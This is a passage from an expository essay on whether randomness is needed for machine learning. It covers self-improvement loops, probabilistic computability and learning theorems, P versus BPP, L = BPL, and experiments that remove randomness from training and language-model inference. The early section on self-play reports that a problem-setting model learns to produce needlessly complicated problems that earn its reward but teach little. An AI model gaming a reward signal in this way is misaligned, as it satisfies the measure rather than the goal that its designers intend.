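Most of the gain in such systems tends to come early. In *CoEvoBench* (2026), which tests whether language models can repeatedly improve other AI systems, the first new version brought the largest single gain in 25 of 28 successful runs. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) gave models 50 rounds of feedback on mathematics problems. On one set of problems, the average gain was 16.7% over the first 20 rounds and 2.2% over the other 30. In one long *CoEvoBench* run, only two late versions beat the previous best. Both times, the system had revised the code around the model and then retrained the model to suit it. Changing both together may allow further improvement when neither change would help alone.

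A system can also keep changing without improving. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) asked models to rewrite their own standing instructions repeatedly and let them decide when to stop. Claude Opus 4.5 usually stopped within three rounds, on the grounds that further changes without evidence of a problem would be dishonest. GPT-4o almost never stopped, and in one run it added material for 101 rounds. It could evidently keep producing new text indefinitely, but that kind of novelty is close to noise.

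A model retrained on its own work can get worse, as Li and colleagues' judge did. In a method called R-Zero, one model sets mathematics problems and another answers each of them several times. No outside source supplies the right answers, so the most common answer counts as correct. The problem-setter earns the highest reward when about half the answers agree. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this loop for 15 rounds in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*. Accuracy on separate problems peaked in round 4 and began to decline in round 9.

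They also measured how much each round added. They trained a small language model on the problems and answers from one round, then compared its prediction error on the next round's text with its error on the text it had trained on. The difference fell to zero in round 3, just before accuracy peaked, so it gave an early warning. But it doesn't measure only what there is to learn, because a round of gibberish would also be hard to predict and would score high.

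*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) offers an explanation for such plateaus. Two models that set each other problems can in principle keep learning without limit, but in practice the problem-setter learns to produce needlessly complicated problems, which earn the reward but teach the other model little. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that self-play works remarkably well where a program can check the results, as in formal theorem proving. It treats collapse as the normal outcome when nothing controls which examples enter the training data or ties the reward to reality.

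Language models normally choose their words partly at random, including in the loops that decline, so a lack of randomness doesn't explain why these systems level off. The best case for adding more randomness comes from *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026), which found that the problems in R-Zero lose their variety early in training. The paper proposes making randomly chosen words unavailable to the problem-setter during training, so that it can't keep reusing the same phrases. A pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed can choose which words to leave out, so this method can be deterministic.

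## What randomness adds in theory

A pseudo-random generator can replace coin flips in many learning programs, but this doesn't refute step 4 of the argument from determinism. Step 4 could still be right if real coin flips let a machine reach results that no deterministic program can. Mathematicians have looked for such results since the 1950s and have found a few.

### Computing with a coin

In *Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (1956), De Leeuw, Moore and colleagues asked whether a machine with a random device could compute anything that a deterministic machine could not. Their machines run for ever and print symbols, such as whole numbers. A machine enumerates a set if it eventually prints every member and nothing else. A deterministic machine can enumerate the prime numbers or the programs that eventually stop, but Turing's 1936 work implies that no deterministic machine can enumerate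 the programs that never stop.

A coin machine may print something different each time it runs, so it is less clear what it enumerates. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, goes through several examples from the 1956 paper. One machine prints the number r whenever the longest run of heads so far is r. It will print every positive whole number with probability 1, although an endless run of tails is possible.

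De Leeuw and colleagues considered two definitions of what it means for a coin machine to enumerate a set. Under the strict one, the machine must have a nonzero probability of printing exactly that set. Under the loose one, the set must consist of exactly those items that have a better than even chance of being printed. They proved that coin machines can enumerate the same sets under either definition. With a fair coin, these are exactly the sets that a deterministic machine can enumerate.

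The proof replaces one random run with a record of all possible runs. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov (2023), in *Enumerating Complexity Revisited*, picture this record with ants. A single ant of weight 1 starts running the program. Whenever an ant reaches a coin flip, it splits into two ants of half its weight, one for heads and one for tails. There are only finitely many ants at any moment, so a deterministic machine can follow them all. For each number, the machine adds up the weight of the ants that have printed it, and prints the number once the total passes 1/2. Suppose the program prints 7 if the first flip is tails or if the first two flips are both heads. After two flips, ants with a total weight of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 have printed 7, so the deterministic machine prints it too.

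This covers the loose definition. A machine that meets only the strict one might print the right set just once in a million runs. But if an event that depends on endless flips has any chance of happening, some opening sequence of flips makes it nearly certain. With that sequence written into its program, the machine meets the loose definition too. The theorem requires only that such a program exist, even if nobody knows which sequence to use. The program can also be short. Shekhovtsov and Zakharov prove that if a random program prints a set with probability 1 in 2^k, some deterministic program of about 2k bits, ignoring smaller terms, prints it too. For a chance of one in a million, that is about 40 bits.

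The same holds for a biased coin if the bias is computable, meaning that a program can print its digits one after another. A coin that lands heads one time in three splits each ant unequally. But a coin with a non-computable bias does give a machine new powers, and most real numbers are non-computable because there are far more real numbers than programs.

The machine measures that coin's bias by flipping it and counting heads, and it prints each digit once the margin of error is small enough to settle it. A million flips give the bias to within about 0.001, and each further decimal place takes about a hundred times as many. If the machine keeps the chance of error below 1/200 for the first digit and halves that limit for each later digit, it has at least a 99% chance of printing every digit correctly, which no deterministic machine can do unaided.

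This half of the theorem seems to support step 4, but de Leeuw and colleagues also proved that a deterministic machine given the digits of the bias as input can enumerate exactly the same sets. So the extra power comes from the value of the bias, and flipping the coin is one way to read it, much as the tap program read a pipe's width through its meter. Whether any physical coin has a non-computable bias is a question for physics.

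If a machine copies its fair coin flips to its output, it will print a non-computable sequence with probability 1, and no deterministic machine can print a non-computable sequence. This doesn't contradict the theorem, though Phillips thinks the result for fair coins seems to be nonsense. Each particular infinite sequence, computable or not, has probability zero. The computable ones can be listed, one for each program that prints one, so together they still have probability zero, and the coin is practically certain to miss them all. Similarly, an idealised dart thrown at a number line is almost sure to land on an irrational number, but it has no chance of landing exactly on √2.

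So a coin machine will print a non-computable sequence, but nobody can choose one in advance and have the machine print it. A second run will print a different sequence. A defender of step 4 can fairly say that no human specified the sequence, but it is harder to say that the machine learned it, since the sequence records only how the coin fell.

### Learning with a coin

In 1967 the computer scientist E. Mark Gold proposed a model called learning in the limit. A learner sees the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on of an unknown computable function and guesses a program for the function. It may revise its guess any number of times, but it succeeds only if it eventually settles on one correct program. A collection of functions is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every function in it.

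Leonard Pitt proved in 1989 that if a coin-flipping learner succeeds with probability above 1/2 on every function in a collection, some deterministic learner succeeds on all of them. Suppose the coin-flipping learner succeeds 60% of the time. The deterministic learner simulates it on every possible sequence of coin flips and looks for a moment after which at least 55% of the runs, weighted by probability, never change their guesses. It can't confirm that it has found such a moment, so it assumes it has and picks a later one whenever too many runs change their guesses. Eventually it picks a moment that works.

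The ants that end up right carry at least 60% of the weight, and those that have stopped changing their guess by the chosen moment carry at least 55%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so the groups overlap, and at least one ant's guess at that moment is correct. The deterministic learner crosses out every guessed program that has given a wrong value so far. It combines the rest into one program, which runs them all side by side and returns the first answer any of them gives. Once the learner has crossed out every program that ever gives a wrong value, the combination is always right, because the correct program remains and always answers.

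This doesn't work when the chance of success is exactly 1/2. Take two collections of functions. In the first, f(0) is the number of a program that computes f, in some fixed numbering of all programs, so a learner can succeed by reading f(0) and guessing that program. In the second, f is zero from some point on, so a learner can succeed by guessing that the values seen so far are followed by zeros forever. A learner that tosses a coin to choose between these methods has at least an even chance of learning any function in either collection.

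No deterministic learner can handle both collections. Given any deterministic learner that handles the second, we can write a program that simulates it and chooses each stretch of the function to make the learner change its guess. This is always possible because, after any finite stretch, the function could continue with zeros forever, or with a 1 and then zeros forever. Both continuations belong to the second collection, so the learner must end with a different guess for each, and at least one of them makes it abandon its present guess. By a standard construction, the program can also put its own number in f(0), so the function belongs to the first collection, but the learner never settles on a guess for it.

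Coin flips add only a modest amount here. Two deterministic learners, one for each method, match the coin-flipping learner, since one of them always succeeds. In general, as Jain and Sharma explain in *Computational Limits on Team Identification of Languages*, Pitt showed that if p is above 1/(n+1) and at most 1/n, success with probability p is equivalent to success by at least one member of a team of n deterministic learners. One deterministic computer can run the whole team. We may not be able to tell which member is right, just as we can't tell whether a coin-flipping learner chose the right method. Jain and Sharma point out that this sometimes doesn't matter. If several learners were trying to work out an alien language from radio signals, each could reply in the language it had guessed, and only one would have to be right to establish contact.

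Learning is harder if the learner gets only one guess. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in 1979 that a deterministic learner can then match any coin-flipping learner that succeeds with probability above 2/3, a result Ambainis reviews in *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*. Suppose a coin-flipping learner is right 70% of the time. A deterministic learner can simulate it on every possible sequence of coin flips until sequences with a total probability of more than 2/3 have led to a guess. At most 30% lead to a wrong guess, so more than 36% have led to a correct one. The deterministic learner then makes its own single guess, a program that runs all the guessed programs and returns any answer backed by more than a third of the total probability, which the wrong guesses can't reach. If the probability of success is exactly 2/3, right and wrong guesses can each have a probability of a third, and the vote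 can tie.

At or below the threshold, teams again match the coin, at least for probabilities down to 1/2:

| Probability of success | Deterministic learners needed if guesses can change | Deterministic learners needed with one guess |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | One | One |
| Above 3/5, up to 2/3 | One | Three, two of them right |
| Above 4/7, up to 3/5 | One | Five, three of them right |
| Exactly 1/2 | Two, one of them right | Four, two of them right |

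A team of four learners, at least two of which must succeed, can learn collections that a team of two cannot when at least one must succeed, so what a team can learn depends on more than the proportion of successful learners. Below 1/2, the thresholds for a single guess become peculiar, starting with 24/49, 20/41 and 18/37. The proof that found all the thresholds between 12/25 and 1/2 was more than 100 pages long.

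Results on language learning also support step 4. Here a learner sees only correct sentences, in any order, and no negative examples (strings of words marked as not being sentences). Jain and Sharma prove that a coin-flipping learner with an even chance of success can learn collections of languages that no deterministic team with at least half its members successful can learn. They suggest that the lack of negative examples causes this difference, since coin-flipping learners and deterministic teams match again when they receive those too. Jain, Martin and Stephan (2006), in *Absolute versus probabilistic classification in a logical setting*, mention another exception. In one version of conservative learning, where a learner may drop a guess only if the data contradict it, a coin-flipping learner can learn more than a deterministic one whenever the required probability of success is below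 1.

Randomness can also help when it is in the data rather than in the learner. Jain and colleagues describe a source that produces each number x in an unknown set with probability 1/2^(x+1) and otherwise produces a blank. If 3 is in the set, it turns up about once in 16 draws. If it hasn't appeared after a thousand draws, the learner can safely assume that it isn't in the set, because the chance of missing it would be about 1 in 10^28. A deterministic learner can therefore recover the missing negative examples with probability 1.

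### Saving time with a coin

De Leeuw and colleagues warned that their theorem does not show how fast the two kinds of machine perform a finite task. Flipping coins might save a machine so much time that a deterministic machine could not match its speed in practice.

Turing thought it was probably wise to give a learning machine a random element, because learning is a search for satisfactory behaviour and a systematic search may begin with an enormous block that contains no solutions. His example was to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The only answer is 81, which is (8 + 1)². Counting up from 51 reaches it on the 31st trial, and counting down from 199 reaches it on the 119th. Random draws that may repeat take 149 trials on average, more than either count. Because the answer must be a perfect square, we could instead test only the seven squares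 in the range, of which 81 is the second.

Turing said that the random method suits problems with many solutions. Suppose every number from 150 to 199 were a solution. Counting up would take 100 trials to find one, while random draws would take about three. A pseudo-random order would usually do as well as random draws, and would be slow only if the solutions came late in that order.

Theorists compare deterministic and probabilistic machines using two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and BPP. P contains the problems that a deterministic machine can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. BPP contains those that a probabilistic machine can solve that quickly with at most a one-in-three chance of error on every input. Taking the majority answer from 101 runs reduces that chance to less than one in a thousand. Every problem in P is also in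 BPP. Most theorists believe that the two classes are the same, which would mean that doing without coin flips raises the number of steps to at most some power of what it was.

They believe this because a good enough pseudo-random generator would make coin flips unnecessary. An algorithm that flips a coin 1,000 times has 2^1000 possible runs, far too many to try. But suppose a generator could stretch 20-bit seeds into 1,000-bit sequences that worked as well as coin flips for this algorithm. There are only about a million 20-bit seeds, so a deterministic machine could run the algorithm with the sequence from each seed and take the majority answer.

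In 1997 Russell Impagliazzo and Avi Wigderson proved that suitable generators exist if some problem that can be solved in exponential time is so hard that it needs circuits of exponential size. The generator uses answers to this problem as its "random" bits. If a fast algorithm could tell these bits from coin flips, someone could use it to predict the next bit, and so solve the problem faster than its hardness allows. *Opening Up the Distinguisher*, by Doron, Pyne and Tell, takes a similar approach to machines with little memory.

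Assumptions about hardness can fail. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) mentions in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an assumption about a well-known logic problem. Impagliazzo and Wigderson need a hard problem from a much wider class, so their assumption still stands.

P would also equal BPP if far fewer problems were hard. This follows from a proof by Clemens Lautemann, which Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) sets out. Suppose an algorithm uses 400 flips and errs less than once in a million times. We fix 400 patterns, each a list of flips to reverse, and apply each pattern separately to a sequence of flips to get 400 altered sequences. If the right answer is yes, nearly every sequence leads to yes, and some choice of patterns gives *every* starting sequence at least one altered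 version that does. If the right answer is no, fewer than one sequence in a million leads to yes, so whichever 400 patterns we fix, fewer than 400 starting sequences in a million have an altered version that leads to yes.

The answer is therefore yes exactly when some set of patterns works for every starting sequence, a condition that doesn't involve chance. If P = NP, meaning that machines can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, then a deterministic machine can quickly test this condition, so P = BPP. Aaronson puts the probability that P and NP differ at 96%, so few people expect to prove P = BPP this way. Still, coin flips could save a great deal of time only if P and NP differ and Impagliazzo and Wigderson's assumption is false.

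P = BPP has not been proved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematical results, including L = BPL, which Aaronson (2026) described in *The Mathocalypse* as one of the great conjectures of this kind "short of P=BPP". Nobody seems to have announced a proof of P = BPP since then.

Researchers have been replacing randomized algorithms with deterministic ones, problem by problem, for decades. In the 1970s the fast methods for testing whether a large number is prime used random choices, but in 2002 Manindra Agrawal, Neeraj Kayal and Nitin Saxena found a deterministic method that runs in polynomial time. Aaronson reports that on 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic algorithm for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a whole network. Its running time is proportional to the size of the network. Only a randomized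 algorithm had achieved that before, though the best deterministic one was already very close. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra produced the main ideas.

### L = BPL

L = BPL is about memory. L contains the problems that a deterministic machine can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. Recording one position in a million-character input takes 20 bits, and such a machine can keep track of only a fixed number of positions at once. BPL contains the problems that a machine with the same memory limit can solve if it can also flip coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of error.

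Random choices seem very useful to a machine with so little memory. Someone who picks a random passage at every junction of a maze with two-way passages will almost certainly reach the exit in a reasonable time, if there is one, and needs to remember only the current junction. Omer Reingold published the first deterministic method that needs equally little memory in 2005. In the general problem, passages can be one-way, and the task is to estimate the probability that a random walk ends in a particular place. A machine with little memory has few possible states, so we can treat each state as a junction and each coin flip as a choice of passage.

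*Another way to show BPL ⊆ CL and BPL ⊆ P* (Cook, 2025) replaces the coin with a switch at each junction that points left or right. The walker follows the switch and then reverses it, so the next visitor goes the other way. Over many walks, the numbers of left and right turns at each junction differ by at most one, and the walkers visit each place about as often as random walkers would. But this takes one bit of memory for every junction, far more than a machine in L has, so Cook's method borrows memory that already holds other data and restores it afterwards.

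OpenAI's proof works without the extra memory. Xie (2026) explains in *What the Machine Invented* that earlier methods computed the probabilities of longer and longer walks by repeated squaring and had to store a hierarchy of seeds. The best of them, by William Hoza, needed memory proportional to log^(3/2) n / √(log log n) for an input of length n. The new proof starts with a table of the probabilities of moving between junctions and corrects it in about log n stages. Each stage splits the large entries among copies of junctions, which shrinks the largest entry by a fixed factor and at most doubles the number of junctions in use. The method makes random choices, but they take only about log n bits in all, so a deterministic machine can go through every possible set of choices with a counter that fits in its memory.

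OpenAI also released a version for the proof checker Lean, which covers the equality itself for Turing machines with several tapes. So coin flips don't let machines with this little memory solve any more yes-or-no problems.

### An opponent who can run the program

In all these comparisons, the problem stays the same whatever the machine does. Randomness helps more if someone can change the problem in response to the machine's behavior.

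Suppose a machine has to predict a series of bits chosen by an opponent who has a copy of its program. The opponent can make any deterministic machine wrong every time by running the copy to see the next prediction and then supplying the opposite bit. If the machine tosses a coin instead, it will be right half the time on average, because the opponent can't know how the coin will land. Pitt's threshold depends on the same trick, since the function that a deterministic learner can't settle on comes from a program that simulates that learner.

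The gap is smaller if the opponent has less freedom. In the standard version, the machine hears predictions from N advisers, called experts, before it makes its own. Each expert has a weight, initially 1, and whenever an expert is wrong, the machine multiplies that expert's weight by 1 − ε, where ε is a small number. The machine follows an expert picked at random, with probability proportional to weight. If the best expert makes m errors, the machine's average number of errors is at most

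(1 + ε)m + (ln N)/ε

for any ε up to 1/2. To see why, note that each round shrinks the total weight by a fraction ε times the machine's chance of being wrong. After M errors on average, the total is at most N·e^(−εM). But the best expert alone still has a weight of (1 − ε)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that, so M can't be much larger than m.

Suppose one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and the better of them is wrong in 100 of 1,000 rounds. With ε = 0.037, the randomized machine makes at most about 122 errors on average, while guessing by coin flip would average 500. A deterministic machine can use the same weights and choose the prediction with more total weight behind it. Its guaranteed limit is exactly twice as high, about 245 errors, and holds even if the opponent has the program.

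No deterministic method can do better than this factor of two in general. With the same two experts, an opponent who chooses every bit can make a deterministic machine wrong in all 1,000 rounds, even though one of the experts must be right in at least 500. The coin therefore roughly halves the worst-case number of errors, but the deterministic machine still learns which expert to trust.

A deterministic machine can lose to such an opponent even after learning the opponent's rule. It might correctly conclude that the next bit will always be the opposite of its prediction, and even print this rule on a separate screen. Its predictions would still be wrong every time, because each one causes the next bit to be the opposite.

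A secret seed often works as well as a coin. If the machine uses a cryptographic generator, an opponent with limited computing time who has the program but not the seed can't keep the machine's accuracy much below 50%. An opponent who could would have a fast way to tell the generator's output from coin flips, which such generators are designed to prevent. The programmer could even choose the seed, as long as nobody else learns it.

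A secret seed cannot protect a machine indefinitely against an opponent with unlimited time. The opponent can list all the seeds that fit the machine's predictions so far, work out what most of them would predict next, and supply the opposite. Whenever the machine is right, its seed was in the minority, so the opponent can cross out at least half the list. A machine with a 256-bit seed can therefore be right at most 256 times, however long the game lasts. The toy generator that multiplies by 5 and adds 3 has only sixteen seeds, so it would be right at most four times, and the opponent could do the work by hand. To keep working against any opponent indefinitely, a machine needs a supply of fresh random bits.

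### Identical machines

Random coin flips also help machines that have to behave differently from one another. Suppose two identical robots meet in a narrow corridor and one has to give way. They run the same deterministic program, start in the same state and receive the same input at every step. Their states therefore match after every step, so if one gives way, the other does too at the same moment. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a network of identical deterministic machines can have this problem when it has to choose a leader, however long the machines exchange messages.

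Coins make the problem easy. Each robot flips one, and if the results differ, the robot with tails gives way. If they match, both flip again. This takes two rounds on average, and the chance that the robots are still stuck after twenty is less than one in a million.

Pseudo-random generators with the same seed would fail because both robots would always get the same result. Different seeds normally work, and here they don't have to be secret, since neither robot is trying to outguess the other. Even different serial numbers are enough if the program makes the robot with the lower number give way. The surroundings can also break the tie. If one robot has a wall on its left and the other has one on its right, a deterministic rule about walls will get them past each other.

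## Learning systems with the randomness removed

Most learning programs today use random numbers throughout training. A defender of step 4 could suspect that the abilities humans didn't specify come from these numbers, despite the theorems about idealised machines. Researchers can check by removing the random numbers and seeing whether the program still learns.

Chance enters a modern learning system in five main places:

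| Source | What it does | Where it normally comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Gives each part of the network a different start | Pseudo-random generator |
| Order of the data | Settles which examples the program learns from together | Pseudo-random generator |
| Exploration | Makes the program try actions that it doesn't rate highest | Pseudo-random generator |
| Sampling of outputs | Picks each piece of a language model's text according to its probabilities | Pseudo-random generator |
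| Hardware timing | Can change the order of additions, and so the last digits of a sum | The chip itself |

Fixing the generator's seed fixes everything on this list except the timing. If the programmer also fixes the order of the arithmetic, the whole run is deterministic.

Some experiments keep the pseudo-random numbers but make the run exactly repeatable, which tests whether learning needs real chance. Others replace the pseudo-random numbers with a plain rule, which tests whether learning needs anything that resembles chance. A repeatable run in which a machine learns something humans didn't specify is enough for a counterexample to step 4, but replacing the numbers with a plain rule also shows what they contributed to learning.

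### One game learned five times

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, made a whole training run repeatable. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards for what it does instead of from examples of right answers. Their program used deep Q-learning, a method that had already learned to play Atari video games from the picture on the screen. A neural network estimates how many points will follow each possible move. After a move, the program adjusts its weights to bring the estimate closer to

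points just won + γ × best estimate for the next screen

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. The program stores its last million moves and learns from small random batches of them. It explores by making random moves, at first all the time and later one time in ten.

The game was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The researchers gave every source of chance its own random number generator and seed, and set the GPU to compute deterministically. They trained five networks for 20 million steps each. The five had identical weights whenever the researchers compared them, and each averaged 146.7 points at the end, compared with about 2 for random moves.

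They then let one source vary at a time, again with five runs each:

| What differed between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0 |
| Order of arithmetic on the GPU | 126.5 | 15.7 |
| Batches of stored moves | 132.8 | 8.9 |
| Exploratory moves | 126.9 | 21.4 |
| Starting weights | 108.6 | 47.4 |

Five identical runs count as only one, so the top line is not evidence that determinism improves learning. Another set of seeds could have produced a much lower score. But the program did learn the game with no real randomness in the run, and nobody had told it how to play.

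The GPU line shows how sensitive this kind of learning is to small rounding differences. They didn't change the program's moves for tens of thousands of steps. After that, the runs met different situations, learned different things from them, and drifted further apart. The same deterministic program also learned differently on a second machine with another type of GPU and other software versions, though each machine could repeat its own results exactly.

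The Atari simulator was originally deterministic too, which caused a different problem. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone mention earlier studies in which simple programs did well by memorising a sequence of moves. If the game always unfolds the same way, a player can win without looking at the screen. In 2018 Marlos Machado and colleagues therefore added "sticky actions" to the simulator. One time in four, the simulator repeats the program's previous move instead of making the new one. If each move in a memorised sequence differs from the one before, twenty moves will come out as planned only about once in 300 attempts.

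The chance is in the test, where it puts the program in situations it hasn't rehearsed. A tester can do that in other ways, so this doesn't show that determinism reduces learning to memorising. The Breakout experiment began each of its 100 test games from a different position prepared in advance. When the researchers trained a separate group of networks with sticky actions, a seeded generator decided which moves would stick.

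### Every picture at every step

The Breakout program still used numbers that looked random. Two experiments from 2021 went further and replaced some of those numbers with fixed rules.

Neural networks normally learn from small random batches of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent. This saves computing time because a small batch is enough to estimate roughly how the weights should change. Many researchers came to believe that the noise in these estimates also helped, by moving the network away from solutions that fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Some thought this was the main reason neural networks work at all.

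Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, tested this by using all the training data at every step. They worked with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, such as frogs and aeroplanes, with 50,000 pictures for training. With the usual settings, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points, and they then recovered it in stages:

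| Training method | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Random batches of 128, 300 passes through the data | 95.70% |
| All pictures at every step, 300 passes | 75.42% |
| The same, with 3,000 passes and a gentler schedule | 87.36% |
| The same, with a limit on the size of each correction | 93.85% |
| The same, with larger steps and an added penalty | 95.54% |
| The same, with the penalty computed on smaller groups | 95.68% |

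The penalty in the last two lines explains much of what the noise had been doing. Theorists had worked out that training on small batches has a side effect, roughly the same as adding this to the error that the network tries to reduce:

penalty = (τ/4) × average over the batches of ‖g‖²

Here τ is the step size, g is the correction computed from one batch, and ‖g‖ is its length. Suppose half of the pictures would push a weight up by 3 and the other half down by 3. The average push is zero, so ordinary training on the full data leaves the weight unchanged. The average of the squares is 9, so the penalty still drives the network towards weights that suit both halves. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty on groups of pictures that they never reshuffled.

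Simpler noise did not help nearly as much. When training used all the pictures, adding random values to each correction lowered accuracy to 61.41%, and multiplying each correction by random values raised it only to 79.25%. Small batches helped because of how their corrections differ from one another, and a formula can reproduce most of that effect.

These runs still flipped and shifted the pictures at random, a common way to get more out of a small collection. In a last test, the researchers made ten altered copies of every picture beforehand, then trained on this fixed set without any randomness. Accuracy was 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for random batches drawn from the same pictures. A random number generator had produced the altered copies and the starting weights before training began, so the test removed chance from the learning but not from the preparations.

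Random batches save a lot of computation. The deterministic method needed ten times as many passes through the data, and Geiping and colleagues don't recommend it for practical use. They also mention artificial problems on which theorists have proved that training on random batches learns far faster than training on the full data. But a programmer can avoid reshuffling with less computation by keeping the small batches and going through them in the same order on every pass, a method that reached 95.25% accuracy.

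### Starting from zeros and ones

Random starting weights make the units in a layer of a neural network differ from the start. If two units in the same layer began with identical weights and connections, they would receive the same corrections, and training would never make them differ. A layer with a thousand such units would be no more useful than a layer with one.

Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar (2021), in *ZerO Initialization*, replaced random starting weights with a fixed pattern of zeros and ones. Most layers start by passing on what they receive, but where a layer has more units than inputs, the surplus units receive nothing. Zhao and colleagues proved that training can't overcome this, because its changes to the weights of later layers can't spread over more independent directions than there are inputs. For pictures of handwritten digits with 784 pixels, the limit stayed at 784 even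 when they made the layers much wider.

They avoided this by mixing the inputs wherever a layer widens. The smallest version of the mixture turns two inputs, a and b, into a + b and a − b, and larger versions combine more inputs in the same way. Because the network replaces negative values with zero, different mixtures pass on different information, and the surplus units become useful. (The pattern therefore contains some minus ones as well, and a fixed scaling factor.)

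The fixed start worked as well as a random one. On CIFAR-10 the error was 5.13%, against 5.15% for a widely used random method. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with a thousand categories, it was 23.43% against 23.46%. Each figure is an average over ten runs, in which the order of the pictures was still random. Small language models with up to eight layers also did about as well from either start. With ten or twenty layers, the randomly started models failed to train, while those with the fixed start kept improving.

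The same paper also contains evidence that chance can help a network learn. ConstNet, an earlier deterministic scheme, starts with identical features throughout the network. Its error on CIFAR-10 was 72.39%, not far from the 90% that guessing would give. When the GPU added numbers in an uncontrolled order, the error fell to 5.41%. The changes in order caused tiny rounding differences, which were enough to make the identical units diverge so that training could reduce the error.

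Here a machine learned with the help of a physical accident and barely learned without it. Even in this case, which is about as clear as a defender of step 4 could want, the accident only made the units unequal. It supplied no information about frogs or aeroplanes. The fixed pattern of zeros and ones also makes the units unequal, and it gives slightly better results without any accident.

Neither of the 2021 experiments removed all the randomness, since Geiping and colleagues kept random starting weights and Zhao and colleagues kept the random order. The experiments also mostly concern tasks in which people had already chosen the categories and labelled the pictures. They don't show that a network could train without anything random-looking on problems where nobody knows the answers.

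### Making language models repeat themselves

Researchers who remove randomness from large language models have mostly done so to make the results repeatable. In September 2025, Thinking Machines asked Alibaba's large open model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token instead of sampling. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

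The answers differed because the batch size on the server varied. Thinking Machines rewrote the operations that add up long lists of numbers so that each sum ran in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The rewritten operations were slower. In a test on a smaller model, 1,000 replies took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Later papers tried to reduce this slowdown. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single customer who wants a repeatable answer can force everybody in the batch onto the slower operations, which cut the server's output by 56% in one test. It proposes producing text at full speed, checking it afterwards with a fixed calculation, and redoing the parts that fail, so that only the customers who need repeatable answers add to the work. Xin, Feng and colleagues (November 2026) describe a faster method in *Detent*. Many fast routines already give the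 same result for any batch size, and the differences arise because the server switches between routines. By fixing the few values that control the switching, they got repeatable answers while taking 4% to 17% longer per token, whereas the deterministic modes of existing servers took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that models from several companies produced identical bits as long as the type of chip, the software and the number format stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights rounded to whole numbers. The researchers traced these exceptions to particular routines for converting the weights back, and one of the affected models became deterministic with a different routine. In their tests, the size and shape of a batch could affect the answer, but changing the contents of the other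 requests in it never did.

Agreement between different types of chip is harder to get. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Splitting the work among more chips seemed to increase the variation on one type of GPU, but not consistently on the other. Cooper and colleagues found some differences in the models' raw outputs even when the order of addition was fixed in the main layers. Two types of GPU agreed to the last bit at 98.4% of 3.4 million positions. A third type agreed at only 9.6%, though the differences were minute. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repeatability for large models a "tractable engineering problem", and the falling costs support this, at least for a single type of chip.

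Training is repeatable too. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that two separate reinforcement learning runs of the model Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes deterministic routines for a far larger model, which has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens of text. In one routine, each small processor on the chip keeps its own subtotal, and the chip then adds the subtotals in a fixed order. DeepSeek wanted determinism mainly to find faults, because an engineer who can repeat a run exactly can trace a sudden jump in the error to its cause.

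DeepSeek also deliberately rounds some numbers at random. Ordinary rounding turns 2.3 into 2 every time, and such errors can build up. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 with a probability of 30% and into 2 otherwise, so the results average 2.3. A seeded generator can supply the random-looking numbers this requires.

In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences can seriously disrupt training. One program usually generates the model's attempts at a problem as fast as possible, while another calculates the weight updates. Their arithmetic differs slightly, so they compute different probabilities for the same attempt. When Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems this way, its rewards collapsed partway through. Correcting for the difference prevented the collapse, as did making the two programs match to the last bit. Xin and colleagues also saw a standard run collapse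 while a matching one stayed stable.

Exact repeatability is still unusual outside the laboratory. In January 2026, *LLM-42* described it as largely confined to debugging and verification. Companies normally run their leading models with sampling, so those models' achievements come from systems that make random-looking choices. Fixing the seed would make the choices repeatable without reducing their variety, but companies don't need to do this to sell a chatbot. There is therefore little direct evidence from the most capable systems run this way.

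### Why varied attempts help

A model that always takes the most probable next token gives the same reply whenever it gets exactly the same input. This works well for arithmetic, but it doesn't help someone who repeats a prompt to get ten different ideas for a story.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan, Chen Henry Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, looked for the best place to add randomness. One of their tasks imitates riddles such as "What shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The word "sneakers" links shoes and spies, so whoever invents the riddle has to think of it first. In the task, a model learns a network of links between symbols and then has to name two symbols followed by a third that links to both. The score is the share of its outputs that are correct, absent from the training data and different from one another.

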